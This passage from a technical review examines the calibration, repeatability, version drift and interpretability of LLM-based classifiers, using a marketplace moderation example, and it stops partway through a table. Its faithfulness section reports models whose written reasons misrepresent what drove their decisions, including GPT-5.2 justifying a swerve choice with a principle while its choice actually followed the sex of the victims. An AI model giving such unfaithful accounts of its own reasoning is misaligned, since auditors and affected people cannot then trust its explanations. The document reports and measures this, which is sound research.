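Here n_b is the number of items in bin b. Suppose a test of 1,000 listings fills two bins. The first holds 800 verdicts with an average confidence of 0.96, and 93% of them are right. The second holds 200 verdicts with an average confidence of 0.70, and 55% of them are right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.054.

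Even a perfectly calibrated model will show some calibration error on a small test by chance. *Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each ECE by the value expected from such a model on the same test, and treats ratios up to about 1.5 as possibly due to chance.

A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. A program that never flagged anything and always stated a confidence of 0.98 would have an ECE of zero on the marketplace's listings, but its scores would not separate listings that should be flagged from those that should not. Calibration and ranking are different properties, and a classifier can have either without the other. *Does System One Transfer?* (Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on regional languages of Indonesia. Jev's ECE was no higher on these languages than on Indonesian, but its confidence was worse at separating its right answers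 from its wrong ones.

Ranking matters more than calibration for an operator who has labelled examples and only wants a good threshold. The operator can try each threshold on the examples, count the errors and keep the best, even if the scores are not accurate probabilities. Calibration becomes essential when software calculates with the probability. If a missed violation costs the marketplace nine times as much as a false alarm, the cheapest policy is to flag every listing with a probability above 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. That is correct only if 0.10 means a one in ten chance of a violation. Sharma and colleagues tried a rule of this kind for prioritising support tickets, where ranking a ticket too low was a worse error than ranking it too high. Jev's probabilities were too cautious, and acting on them could give worse results than taking its top answer.

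Temperature scaling is a common repair. It raises every probability to the power 1/T and divides by the new total:

new p_k = p_k^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

The developer picks the single number T that best fits a set of labelled examples. A T above 1 lowers the confidence of an overconfident model, and a T below 1 raises the confidence of an underconfident one. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.75 and 0.25. The top label stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

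Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited seven open decision models and found that this often works. On sentence pairs whose shared words are misleading, it cut the ECE of the small model Tev1-0.8B from 0.189 to 0.037. It failed on the written confidences of an ordinary LLM, Qwen3.5-4B. The ECE on another dataset rose from 0.093 to 0.144 because the model used only a few values. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve with two parameters, reduced that ECE to 0.007.

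### Where overconfidence comes from

A label-probability readout can hide uncertainty when it divides by the total for the allowed labels. In the earlier example, a listing scored 0.60 with only 0.05 of the model's probability on other text. The score would also be 0.60 if the model gave the two labels 0.06 and 0.04 and spread the remaining 0.90 over words such as "scam" and "unclear".

Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026) argue in *The Silent Vote* that discarding the probability a model gives to words other than the labels is a major source of overconfidence. In their example, a model would call a text "thrilling" but has to choose between "joy" and "sadness". They instead take the 50 most probable tokens and credit each one's probability to the labels closest to it in meaning. With Qwen-3-1.7B, this lowered the expected calibration error from 0.574 to 0.069 on a set of Reddit comments labelled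 with 28 emotions, and from 0.482 to 0.108 on comments whose toxicity people had disputed. They tested only two models, both small, and emotion labels have unusually many near-synonyms.

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on this explanation. The study tested Jev and two open LLMs, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B. Its prompts gave each option a short code, such as a letter, and told the models to reply with the code only. For a typical question, the allowed codes held 99.7% of Qwen's probability and practically all of Gemma's, so almost none was lost by ignoring other replies. Gemma was still overconfident on multiple-choice questions, where it gave its top option an average probability of 0.936 but was right 72.8% of the time. Short codes and a firm instruction can therefore prevent the loss that Badhe and colleagues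 describe, but the model may be overconfident for other reasons. A developer with access to the probabilities can check for this loss by logging the total on the allowed labels before rescaling them to sum to 1.

Deußer and colleagues ran Jev on 37 public datasets, with one fixed question template for each and no examples. Its calibration depended on the type of question:

- When Jev chose one option from a list, the ECE over all 279,925 answers was 0.028, against 0.063 for Qwen and 0.208 for Gemma. Three large datasets dominate that figure, and the plain average over the 22 datasets was 0.061. Jev was usually overconfident where it was often wrong. On a set of emotions that it classified with 58.5% accuracy, its ECE was 0.279.
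- On single yes/no questions, Jev was slightly too cautious. It gave "yes" an average probability of 0.465, and "yes" was correct 51.8% of the time.
- When one request asked about many labels, most of them rare, Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 0.209, but only 4.1% of the labels applied.

The last result matters most for a marketplace that checks each listing against a dozen rare violations, where the customary threshold of 0.5 would flag far too much. Deußer and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each label using 1,000 labelled examples, then applied these thresholds to new examples. On a test for unfair clauses in terms of service, F1 pooled over all labels rose from 0.499 to 0.748, with no change to the model or the prompt. Tuning the thresholds did not improve results on a test for void clauses in German consumer contracts, where Jev's F1 stayed at 0.204, because no threshold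 could separate void clauses from valid ones well enough using its scores.

Dedicated models are not consistently better calibrated than language models. In the tests by Iqbal and colleagues, the fine-tuned encoder DeBERTa had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.111 on financial sentiment, slightly worse than Jev's 0.095. On requests to a home assistant, the logistic regression on word counts had an ECE of 0.098 and Jev 0.036. On hate speech, Jev was the worst calibrated of the three, with an ECE of 0.279, compared with 0.141 for DeBERTa and 0.069 for the logistic regression. Jev gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to its labels for nearly half of the hate speech posts, and about a third of those labels were wrong.

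### What a decision model's numbers add

Tang and Zheng found no sign that Jev's type of interface improves accuracy by itself, but few of the papers they reviewed could have detected an improvement. Detecting one requires comparing both interfaces on the same underlying model. Of the 27 papers in their audit that evaluated a model, 21 had no label-probability readout to compare with. Most compared Jev with LLMs that wrote out their answers, so any difference in accuracy could have come from either the readout or the model.

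Five papers examined label probabilities. In one, by Yu and Yao, a purpose-built output layer and the ordinary one both averaged 0.761 accuracy with the same model, data and training budget. The audit covers only papers from the first nine days after Jev's release, and all its tests of Jev with a stated version used the same version.

Later work supports distinguishing the readout from the training. Delaunay compared Tev1-4B, a decision model, with Qwen3.5-4B, the LLM it was trained from. Delaunay read the LLM's label probabilities from a single token, which took about as long as a call to the decision model. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, Tev1-4B was right 93.3% of the time and Qwen3.5-4B 86.7%. Such training can also reduce performance. Iqbal and colleagues found that another decision model, Nimble-9B, scored 12 macro-F1 points below its base model on financial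 sentiment.

Some apparent differences between models come from the threshold alone. Delaunay tested two models on detecting messages that try to hijack an AI system. At a threshold of 0.5, Tev1-4B caught 73% of the attacks and Qwen3.5-4B caught 52%. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms, they caught 96% and 95%. The test had only 150 harmless messages, so one or two of them determined each threshold. Still, the 21-point gap at 0.5 is weak evidence of which model is better at ranking attacks above harmless messages.

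Decision models also return a field named "confidence", which is easy to mistake for a second opinion on the answer. Delaunay found that Ollama, a program for running open models, calculates it from the probabilities alone:

confidence = (p_max − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Here p_max is the highest probability and K is the number of options. Deußer and colleagues give an equivalent formula from Jev's own documentation. The field rescales the top probability so that an even split is 0 and certainty is 1. A listing with a probability of 0.60 for one of two labels therefore has a confidence of 0.20, which does not mean that the verdict has a 20% chance of being right.

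An earlier version of Ollama calculated confidence with a different formula, based on how widely the probabilities were spread across the options. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the old formula gives 0.632 and the new one 0.844. A system that acted only on answers with a confidence above 0.8 would have started acting on this answer after the software update, even though the model and its probabilities were the same.

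The confidence field can also mislead when an operator combines labels. Suppose a listing gets 0.40 for "ordinary", 0.30 for "outside payment" and 0.30 for "counterfeit". The probability that it breaks a rule is 0.60, but the top label is "ordinary" and the reported confidence is 0.10. Operators can avoid both problems by storing all the probabilities and setting thresholds on those.

### When violations become rarer or more common

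A threshold that worked in testing can produce very different results when the mix of listings changes. Under a prevalence shift, the categories become more or less common while the items within each stay the same. The marketplace's classifier catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 70 of every 9,800 honest listings. If both rates hold, precision still depends on how many of the 10,000 listings break the rules:

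| Share of listings that violate | Violations | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 45 | 71 | 0.39 |
| 2% | 200 | 180 | 70 | 0.72 |
| 8% | 800 | 720 | 66 | 0.92 |

If a crackdown drives most scammers away, most of the sellers flagged afterward will be honest. This happens with any classifier, from a rule list to a frontier LLM, because the share of flagged sellers who are honest depends only on the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the share of all sellers who are scammers.

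Calibrated scores go out of date in the same way. If violations fall from 2% to 0.5% of listings, the true probability for a listing with an old score of 0.60 drops to about 0.27, and if they rise to 8%, it climbs to about 0.86. An operator who knows the new share can correct each score by multiplying its odds, p / (1 − p), by the ratio of the new overall odds of a violation to the old.

A change in label frequencies does not necessarily affect a trained classifier more than a general model. The classifier learned the old frequencies from its examples, but general models also favor some labels over others. In the hate-speech data that Iqbal and colleagues used, 30.9% of posts were hate speech, but Jev and two open decision models gave that label between 44% and 58% of their total probability.

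Iqbal and colleagues compared Jev with DeBERTa under shift by resampling the test sets to change the share of each category. In their main test of 50 moderate shifts, Jev's ECE rose significantly more than DeBERTa's on only one of five datasets, financial sentiment, by 1.7 points (hundredths of ECE). The size of that gap depended on which shifts they drew, and averaged over 2,000 shifts it was at most one point on any dataset. Under severe shifts, Jev's calibration worsened more than DeBERTa's on all five datasets, but the logistic regression, also a trained model, did worse than Jev on two of them.

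The choice of model affected the error rate much more than the shift did. When the threshold accepted the most confident 80% of answers on financial sentiment, 20.5% of Jev's accepted answers were wrong before the shift and 20.9% after it. For DeBERTa, 7.9% were wrong, and moderate shifts changed its error rate by at most 0.3 percentage points on any dataset. The simulations changed only the class frequencies, but a real wave of scams would probably also bring new wording, which could lower recall.

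Iqbal and colleagues also tried to correct Jev's scores. One method, which needs no labels, estimates the new frequencies from the model's own scores, adjusts the scores to match, and repeats until the estimate settles. On hate speech, this lowered Jev's average ECE under shift only from 0.271 to 0.254. Adding a calibration step fitted on 1,921 labelled posts lowered it to 0.071. Most of that gain came from correcting errors that Jev's scores had before any shift. DeBERTa had needed fewer labelled posts than this to overtake Jev's accuracy on the same task.

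## Repeatability: when the same item gets a different answer

When the marketplace blocks a listing, the seller can delete it and post the same text again. If the second post goes online, the classifier has given two different verdicts on the same text, and the moderator who handles the seller's complaint cannot justify the block by pointing to the listing. The two requests can differ in the model's random sampling, the load on the server, the wording of the question, the list of options, the other questions in the request, or the model itself.

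Overall accuracy can hide such changes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, asked models whether a confidentiality agreement supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. They used 17 statements for each of 30 contracts, or 510 labels. These are the results for Qwen-3.5-4B, a small open LLM, when it received all 17 statements in one request and when it received them one at a time:

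| | Right when asked separately | Wrong when asked separately | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when asked together | 361 | 38 | 399 |
| Wrong when asked together | 34 | 77 | 111 |
| Total | 395 | 115 | 510 |

Accuracy fell only slightly, from 78.2% to 77.5%, but 87 of the 510 answers changed. Of these, 38 went from right to wrong, 34 from wrong to right, and 15 from one wrong label to the other. If each item were a seller, 38 sellers would have lost a correct verdict because of how the marketplace grouped its questions.

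### Sending exactly the same request again

An LLM that writes its answer usually picks each token by a random draw, weighted by the token's probability. The earlier listing had probabilities of 0.60 for "asks for outside payment" and 0.40 for "ordinary", so two runs would disagree 2 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 48% of the time. With 0.95 and 0.05, they would disagree 9.5% of the time. A label-probability readout involves no random draw, and developers can turn off the draw for written answers by setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model pick the most probable token every time.

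On a shared server, the same input can get different answers even at temperature zero. The server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the size of each batch depends on how busy the server is. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) explains that a different batch can change how the processor divides up a long sum, and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order affects the result. For example, with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab identified this effect in 2025 as the main reason LLM servers' output varies at temperature zero.

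The numerical differences are small. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured them in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. In BF16, a number format common in LLMs, the standard deviation of the top token's probability across serving conditions was 0.002 to 0.005. In FP16, which keeps more digits, it was below 0.001. A shift of this size changes a one-token label only if two labels are nearly tied. It can have a larger effect when the model reasons in writing first, because one different word early on can change the text that follows.

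Zhang and colleagues measured how often labels change by sending each request for all 17 labels a second time, and once more with the statements in a different order.

| Model | Labels changed on an identical repeat (of 510) | Labels changed after reordering (of 510) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0 | 83 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0 | 51 |
| Jev 1.13 | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14 | 30 |
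| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33 | 37 |

When given the same items again, the hosted models changed between 0.8% and 6.5% of their labels. No one outside the provider can tell how much of this came from sampling and how much from batching. Each figure comes from a single repeat, so small differences between models mean little. Several of these models also have newer versions. The two Qwen models ran on the researchers' own machines at temperature zero, without written reasoning. In a separate test with reasoning switched on and different sampling settings, Qwen-3.5-4B gave different labels in 39 of 354 pairs of identical requests (11%).

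Taking the majority answer from three identical requests achieved little for the four models on which Zhang and colleagues tried it. It changed accuracy by at most 0.41 percentage points in either direction and tripled the cost. A majority vote cannot correct the many errors that recur on every run.

### Wording and option names

A model can give different verdicts under policies that mean the same thing, as Palla and colleagues found when they changed the punctuation of a moderation prompt. Sharma and colleagues tested decision models on a three-part rule for prioritizing support tickets, which they reworded without changing its meaning. Across the rewordings, Jev's accuracy varied by 24 percentage points, and that of three sizes of Kev, an open decision model, varied by 12 to 18 points. Two versions of Laya, a decision model built on an encoder, varied by only 15 and 7 points, but they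 were barely more accurate than always choosing the most common priority, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

The names of the options matter too. In a decision model, the caller gives each option a short name and a definition, such as "yes" for "a person should inspect this run". Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, swapped the definitions, so that "yes" now stood for "no human attention is needed", and stated the new pairing in the request. A model that follows the definitions should choose the same definition as before and therefore return the other name. These are the shares of decisions in which the model chose a different definition after the swap:

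| Option names | Open-Jev | Jev | Laya |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 19.5% | 32.5% | 76.9% |
| negative / positive | 23.4% | 4.2% | 48.3% |
| 0 / 1 | 3.6% | 2.1% | 6.5% |
| A / B | 26.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% |

Swapping "yes" and "no" reduced Laya's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) from 87.2% to 28.4%, far worse than guessing. Open-Jev, an open model unrelated to TypeSafe, looks steadier, but its balanced accuracy was only about 60% before the swap. Sun and colleagues suggest that Open-Jev may favour one definition whatever the input.

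Few developers would define "yes" as "no", so the swap is a stress test, and its rates don't predict those in ordinary use. But developers can easily create milder conflicts by accident, for instance by using the label "positive" for listings that break a rule. Neutral names help on Jev, but not on every model. When Sun and colleagues replaced descriptive names with letters on questions with three to sixteen options, 52.4% of Laya's choices changed and its accuracy fell from 56.4% to 27.8%, so developers need to test names on the model that will use them.

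### The order and number of options

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,700 difficult exam questions with the options in eight different orders. Jev 1.13 got 845 questions wrong in the original order and 1,076 wrong in at least one of the eight (27.3% more). For Jev 1.14, the count rose from 840 to 1,079 (28.5% more). Accuracy in any one order stayed near 50% and varied by less than two percentage points, because each new order corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

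Some of these failures would have occurred without any reordering. When Song and colleagues sent the original order eight times, the two versions of Jev lost about 9% of the answers they had first got right, compared with 27% to 28% with eight different orders.

The growth of the failure set is a poor way to compare models because it depends on how many failures each model starts with. GPT-6.1 Sol's failures also grew by about 28%, but it began with only about 485, so the 135 new ones were 11% of the answers it had first got right. GLM-5.3-Flash lost 48% of the answers it had first got right. The clearest example of instability that repeated requests miss is AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, an open decision model. It gave each question the same answer in all eight identical requests, but lost 23.2% of its right answers when the order changed.

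The order of the options seems to affect the answer mainly when the leading options are nearly tied. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) turned open LLMs into decision models and also had them judge each option alone, so that order could play no part. With 20 options, over 90% of the changed answers involved at least one of the model's three leading candidates. Clear cases should therefore change less often than borderline ones, and short lists of easy labels less often than exam questions. Delaunay shuffled the options on simpler tasks and found that 9.8% of answers changed for the small model Tev1-0.8B, 2.9% for Tev1-4B and at most 1.3% for the other decision models in that test.

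Adding an irrelevant option can change the answer. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, started with two options for each banking query, the correct label and its strongest rival, and then added a third. Jev's top choice changed for 5% to 6% of the queries, or 15% when the third option was a paraphrase of the rival, but accuracy again hardly changed. Some of the top choices would have changed on an identical repeat, but the odds between the original two options moved by more than repetition could explain.

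So if the marketplace adds "counterfeit" to its list of labels, verdicts may change on listings that have nothing to do with counterfeits. Rajput and colleagues prevented this by asking a separate yes/no question about each option and choosing the one with the highest score, but this made Jev 8.7 percentage points less accurate.

### Other questions in the same request

Delaunay tested whether combining questions in one request changes decision models' answers, by sending a multiple-choice question and a yes/no question separately and then together for 900 inputs. Nimble-9B changed 15.2% of its multiple-choice answers, and Clef-27B changed 13.7% of its yes/no answers. For Laya, d1-3B and the two Tev1 models, at most 0.4% of answers changed. The effect also appeared in Gemma4-8B, an ordinary LLM that wrote out its answers and changed 36.2% of its yes/no answers.

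The effect of adding a second question depends on its content. When Delaunay paired the original question with "Is the text written in English?", Nimble-9B changed only 0.4% of its multiple-choice answers. A marketplace that asks about outside payment and fraud in one request therefore runs a greater risk of changed answers than one that asks about outside payment and language.

Unrelated questions in the same request appear to have little effect on Jev's answers. Rajput and colleagues added up to 128 of them to a request, and the average probability of the correct answer changed by less than 0.0006. Extra text in the input, however, can change the answers. When Zhang and colleagues included the other 16 statements about a contract in the input without asking about them, 15 of 90 answers changed in one set of contracts and 4 of 90 in another.

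### When the model changes

Tang and Zheng also warn of unannounced changes to hosted models. Customers can guard against these by requesting a specific version, where the vendor offers one, and checking which version produced each response. Rajput and colleagues did this for all 299,463 calls and programmed the experiment to stop if a response came from any other version. Sharma and colleagues went further and sent Jev the same 200 test items at the start of each session, so that they could separate results from before and after a change.

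The marketplace could run a similar check every morning on 200 listings. It would catch a large change but probably miss a small one. If an update altered 1% of verdicts, about two of the 200 would change, which is roughly as many as change when Jev repeats an identical run.

Similar failure totals are also weak evidence that two versions give the same answers. Jev 1.13 and 1.14 failed on 845 and 840 of the exam questions, but the contract results above show that many individual verdicts can change even when the totals differ by only four or five. Before upgrading, a customer needs to run both versions on the same listings and review those on which the versions disagree.

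Requesting a fixed version works only while the vendor still offers it. Once the vendor retires that version, the customer has to move to a successor, retest the prompt and reset the threshold. The customer can also no longer rerun an old case on the model that classified it. The successor may also lack a feature the system relied on, such as label probabilities.

PayPal's experience suggests how far stored labels can diverge from those current models would assign. The company collects transcripts of AI coding sessions to train its own model, and had sorted them into 14 categories. Simple rules classified the easy sessions and an LLM classified the rest, with smaller models filling gaps. Later, for *Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu et al., 2026), two current frontier LLMs independently relabelled 500 of the sessions. They agreed with each other on 376, but their shared label matched the stored one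 in only 101 of those (26.9%).

Weng and colleagues attribute the drift to changes in the models, the prompts and the set of categories since the labels were first stored, but they report no test that separates the three. Some of the mismatch may not be drift, since the rules or the smaller models could have assigned wrong labels from the start. People did not check the sessions, so the two new judges could share mistakes. Ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain so large a gap, because another of the team's LLM judges contradicted its earlier answers on only 8.5% of 177 sessions. Those were simpler yes/no questions, however.

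The team replaced the LLM judge with an open LLM that has a small trained addition and runs on the team's own machines. The team also keeps the versions of the weights and serving software fixed, so vendor updates can no longer change the model's answers. However, the model learned from labels produced by one frontier LLM and will keep repeating any mistakes it learned from them.

### Frozen weights, training seeds and stale models

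A dedicated model avoids most of these problems by design. A fine-tuned BERT-type encoder has no prompt to reword, no list of options to reorder and no other questions in the request. Its weights change only when the owner replaces them, so the same text on the same software and hardware should get the same score next year. The owner can therefore replay a disputed decision. Rule lists and logistic regression have the same advantages. Laya and Open-Jev are also built on encoders, but they lack some of these advantages because they take the options as part of the input.

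The random variation in a dedicated model comes earlier, during training. A number called the seed determines the starting values of the new layer and the order of the training examples. Two encoders trained on the same listings with different seeds can therefore disagree about particular sellers. Fixing the seed doesn't remove all the variation. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* cites several studies in which numerical differences during training caused about as much variation on their own as a new seed did.

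Weng and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter LLM. Two training runs used the same seed and differed only slightly, in numerical precision and details of the training program, but ended 1.1 percentage points apart on 7,371 test items. They also retrained the model on a later release of the data, with a different seed and other changes, and its accuracy on 111 hard questions rose from 61.3% to 73.0%. They could not tell which change caused the improvement. An owner who retrains every month therefore gets a somewhat different classifier each time, on top of any errors that a deliberate fix introduces.

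Frozen weights also go out of date. Suppose the marketplace trained its encoder in January and dishonest sellers switch to a new payment app in June. The encoder will still classify these listings consistently, but it may let them through every time. Detectors of AI-written text face the same problem whenever authors move to a new LLM, as the title of *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* indicates. The new app will be missing from a frozen LLM's training data too, but adding the app's name to the prompt is quicker than retraining the encoder.

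An LLM with open weights can offer much of the same reproducibility. *DiFR* (2025) describes routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, so results are identical as long as the model, software and processor stay the same. These routines can slow a busy server. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed identical results forced the whole batch through slower routines and cut the server's output by 56%. A small installation may not need them. Delaunay ran seven open decision models on a single graphics card, and repeated requests returned identical numbers.

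The owner has to pin the version of the serving software as well as the weights. Under one version of Ollama, many of Tev1-0.8B's yes/no answers changed when Delaunay sent two questions together, and the problem disappeared after an update. The prompt, the option names and the order of the options also need version numbers, because on many of these models changing any one of them alters more verdicts than repeating an identical request does.

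## Reasons and records: what an auditor can check

Fixing every version lets the marketplace reproduce a disputed verdict, but a seller who has lost a listing also wants to know the reason for it. A logistic regression with a few meaningful features can supply one. Suppose the marketplace's model has three features, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent, and training produced these weights:

z = −4 + 3 × (says "pay outside") + 1.5 × (contains a link) − 1 × (verified seller)

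If an unverified seller's listing contains both the phrase and a link, z is −4 + 3 + 1.5 = 0.5, which the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts into a probability of 0.62. For a verified seller, z drops to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38. Three features allow only eight cases, so an auditor can work out all of them:

| The listing contains | Unverified seller | Verified seller |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the phrase nor a link | 0.02 | 0.01 |
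| A link | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| "Pay outside" | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.62 | 0.38 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the marketplace flags only one of the eight cases. The auditor can tell the seller that the same listing without the link would have scored 0.27 and gone online. The table also shows that the model never flags a verified seller, so a scammer who passes verification can ask for outside payment without being flagged. The price, the spelling and the seller's name cannot affect the score directly, because the formula does not contain them. Tests on sample listings could suggest such conclusions about any classifier but could not prove them. Among the other designs, only a short rule list offers the same certainty.

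The auditor also has to check the code that sets the features. If the code matches only the exact phrase "pay outside", it sets the feature to 0 for a message containing "pay me directly".

### Rudin's argument and its limits

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should use interpretable models for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. The usual remedy was to build a second, simpler model that imitates the black box and present it as an explanation. Rudin objects that a simpler model that always matched the black box could replace it, so any explanation that is still needed must sometimes be wrong. If the explanation matches the black box in 90% of cases, a defendant cannot know whether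 their case is in the other 10%.

A model built to imitate another may use different features, even if it matches every verdict. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Age and criminal history correlate with race in Rudin's data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history.

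Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are usually less accurate. Three if-then rules about age and past crimes predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

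Rudin makes the accuracy claim mainly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age, but a marketplace listing is mostly free text. The loss of accuracy on text can still be modest, as it was for the logistic regression that Iqbal and colleagues trained. But that regression has a weight for each word and word pair in its vocabulary, far more than the seven or so things, give or take two, that Rudin says a person can consider at once.

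Long lists of weights are tiring to read, and correlated words make them misleading too. Suppose "WhatsApp" and "message" almost always appear together. A model could give them weights of +3 and 0, +1.5 and +1.5, or +5 and −2. Each pair adds 3 to the total, so listings that contain both words get the same score in all three cases. An auditor who saw the third pair would conclude from the −2 that the word "message" makes a listing look safer.

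A short formula can also contain a proxy, a feature that stands in for something the model is not supposed to use. If the marketplace verifies only sellers with a local bank account, recent immigrants will pass less often, and their listings will score higher than identical ones from other sellers. The formula gives verification a weight of −1 and has no term for nationality. Rudin says bias is easier to detect and debate in an interpretable model, and here the auditor can at least see that verification affects the score and ask who gets verified. To answer that, the auditor needs data about the sellers, which the formula does not contain.

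Rudin's argument gives no support to fine-tuned encoders, which are as opaque as LLMs.

### Reasons that an LLM writes

An auditor of a prompted classifier can read the policy in the prompt and the reason the LLM writes for its verdict. The policy shows what the marketplace told the model to do, though not how the model interpreted it. The reason, such as "the seller asks for a bank transfer before viewing", seems to give the seller the explanation they wanted, but it is faithful only if it describes what actually led to the label. A reason written after the label cannot have led to it, and even when the reason comes first, something it leaves out may still have determined the label.

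Doubts about the reasons language models give for their answers go back to experiments by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues in 2023. According to Delaunay, this early work found that explanations often seemed plausible to people but did not match the computation that produced the answer. Much of the research relied on prompts designed to mislead the model, or on catching errors in its reasoning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests lose their value as models improve, because a model that is no longer misled by the prompts passes without its explanations necessarily being more faithful.

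They tested instead whether a reason helps someone predict what the model will do next. An LLM answered a yes/no question about a case with a few listed attributes, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second LLM then predicted the first one's answer on a real case that differed in one or two attributes, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the second LLM's errors that the explanation removes:

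gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 0.11 and 0.37. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. An LLM's own explanations therefore seem to contain some information about itself that other models lack.

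However, some explanations led all five predicting LLMs to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, so the men died both times. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. This case was not typical of the misleading explanations. In an income-prediction task, for example, they were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did.

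These results are more useful to someone studying a model's general habits than to a seller disputing one verdict, because the seller cannot tell from the text whether the stated reason is misleading. A free-text listing also contains many more details that the LLM could leave out of its reason than a short list of attributes does. OpenAI and Anthropic both have newer models, whose rates may differ.

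Researchers are also training LLMs to give more faithful reasons. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts a detail into the input and rewards the model for mentioning it in its reason if it changed the decision, and for omitting it otherwise. For example, if adding "I'm moving abroad next week" to a listing changes the verdict, the reason should mention the move. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), training generally improved faithfulness, with some evidence that the improvement carried over to classification tasks outside the training set. That study mostly used one-word explanations and used an attribution method to define a faithful answer, so the trained model can be only as faithful as that method.

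Researchers don't agree on how to measure whether the reasons an LLM gives for its labels are faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for reasons an LLM gives about itself. Until that dispute is settled, an auditor can treat the written reason as a claim to check. If the model says it labelled a listing because of a sentence about a bank transfer, the auditor can delete that sentence, run the listing again and see whether the label changes.

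### Finding the words that mattered

Decision models return no reasons. Willison worried that their scores could contain bias that would be hard to detect, and hoped nobody would use Jev to rank job applicants. In a small experiment, he had Jev score each city in the San Francisco Bay Area on the question "Good city?" Wealthy Cupertino scored highest and East Palo Alto, which is much poorer, scored lowest. The scores did not show whether income, crime, reputation or something else had produced that order.

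Attribution methods try to recover the missing reason by changing the input and watching the score. The simplest is called leave-one-out. It removes one word or feature at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted label falls:

φ_i = p(label | full text) − p(label | text without word i)

Removing the link from the listing that scored 0.62 lowers its score to 0.27, a drop of 0.35. Removing "pay outside" instead lowers it to 0.08, a drop of 0.54, so the phrase mattered more than the link, which is consistent with the weights. Unlike reading the weights, this method also works on an encoder, a decision model or a label-probability readout.

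Leave-one-out fails when two pieces of evidence are each enough on their own. Delaunay gives an example in which removing one of two such cues lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a large drop in evidence, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Given a note about a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, the decision model Tev1-4B gave a probability of 0.987 that he needed immediate care. Removing any single word lowered that probability by less than 0.01, and "glasses", from a sentence about reading glasses, was among the five words whose removal lowered it most.

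KernelSHAP, a more elaborate method, removes many combinations of words, up to 512 in Delaunay's tests. It then scores each word so that the scores of the words present add up, as nearly as possible, to the model's probability. For the stroke note, "slurred" and "sudden" were among its top three words, although "ambulance" came second. LIME is similar but gives more weight to versions closer to the original text.

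To check these methods against a known answer, Delaunay planted rules in the questions, such as "classify as immediate if the note mentions the code word 'saffron'". The models were six of the seven open decision models in the audit, without the largest, Clef-27B. The figures are the share of the top-ranked words that were really code words, counting only cases in which the model had followed the rule:

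| Planted rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
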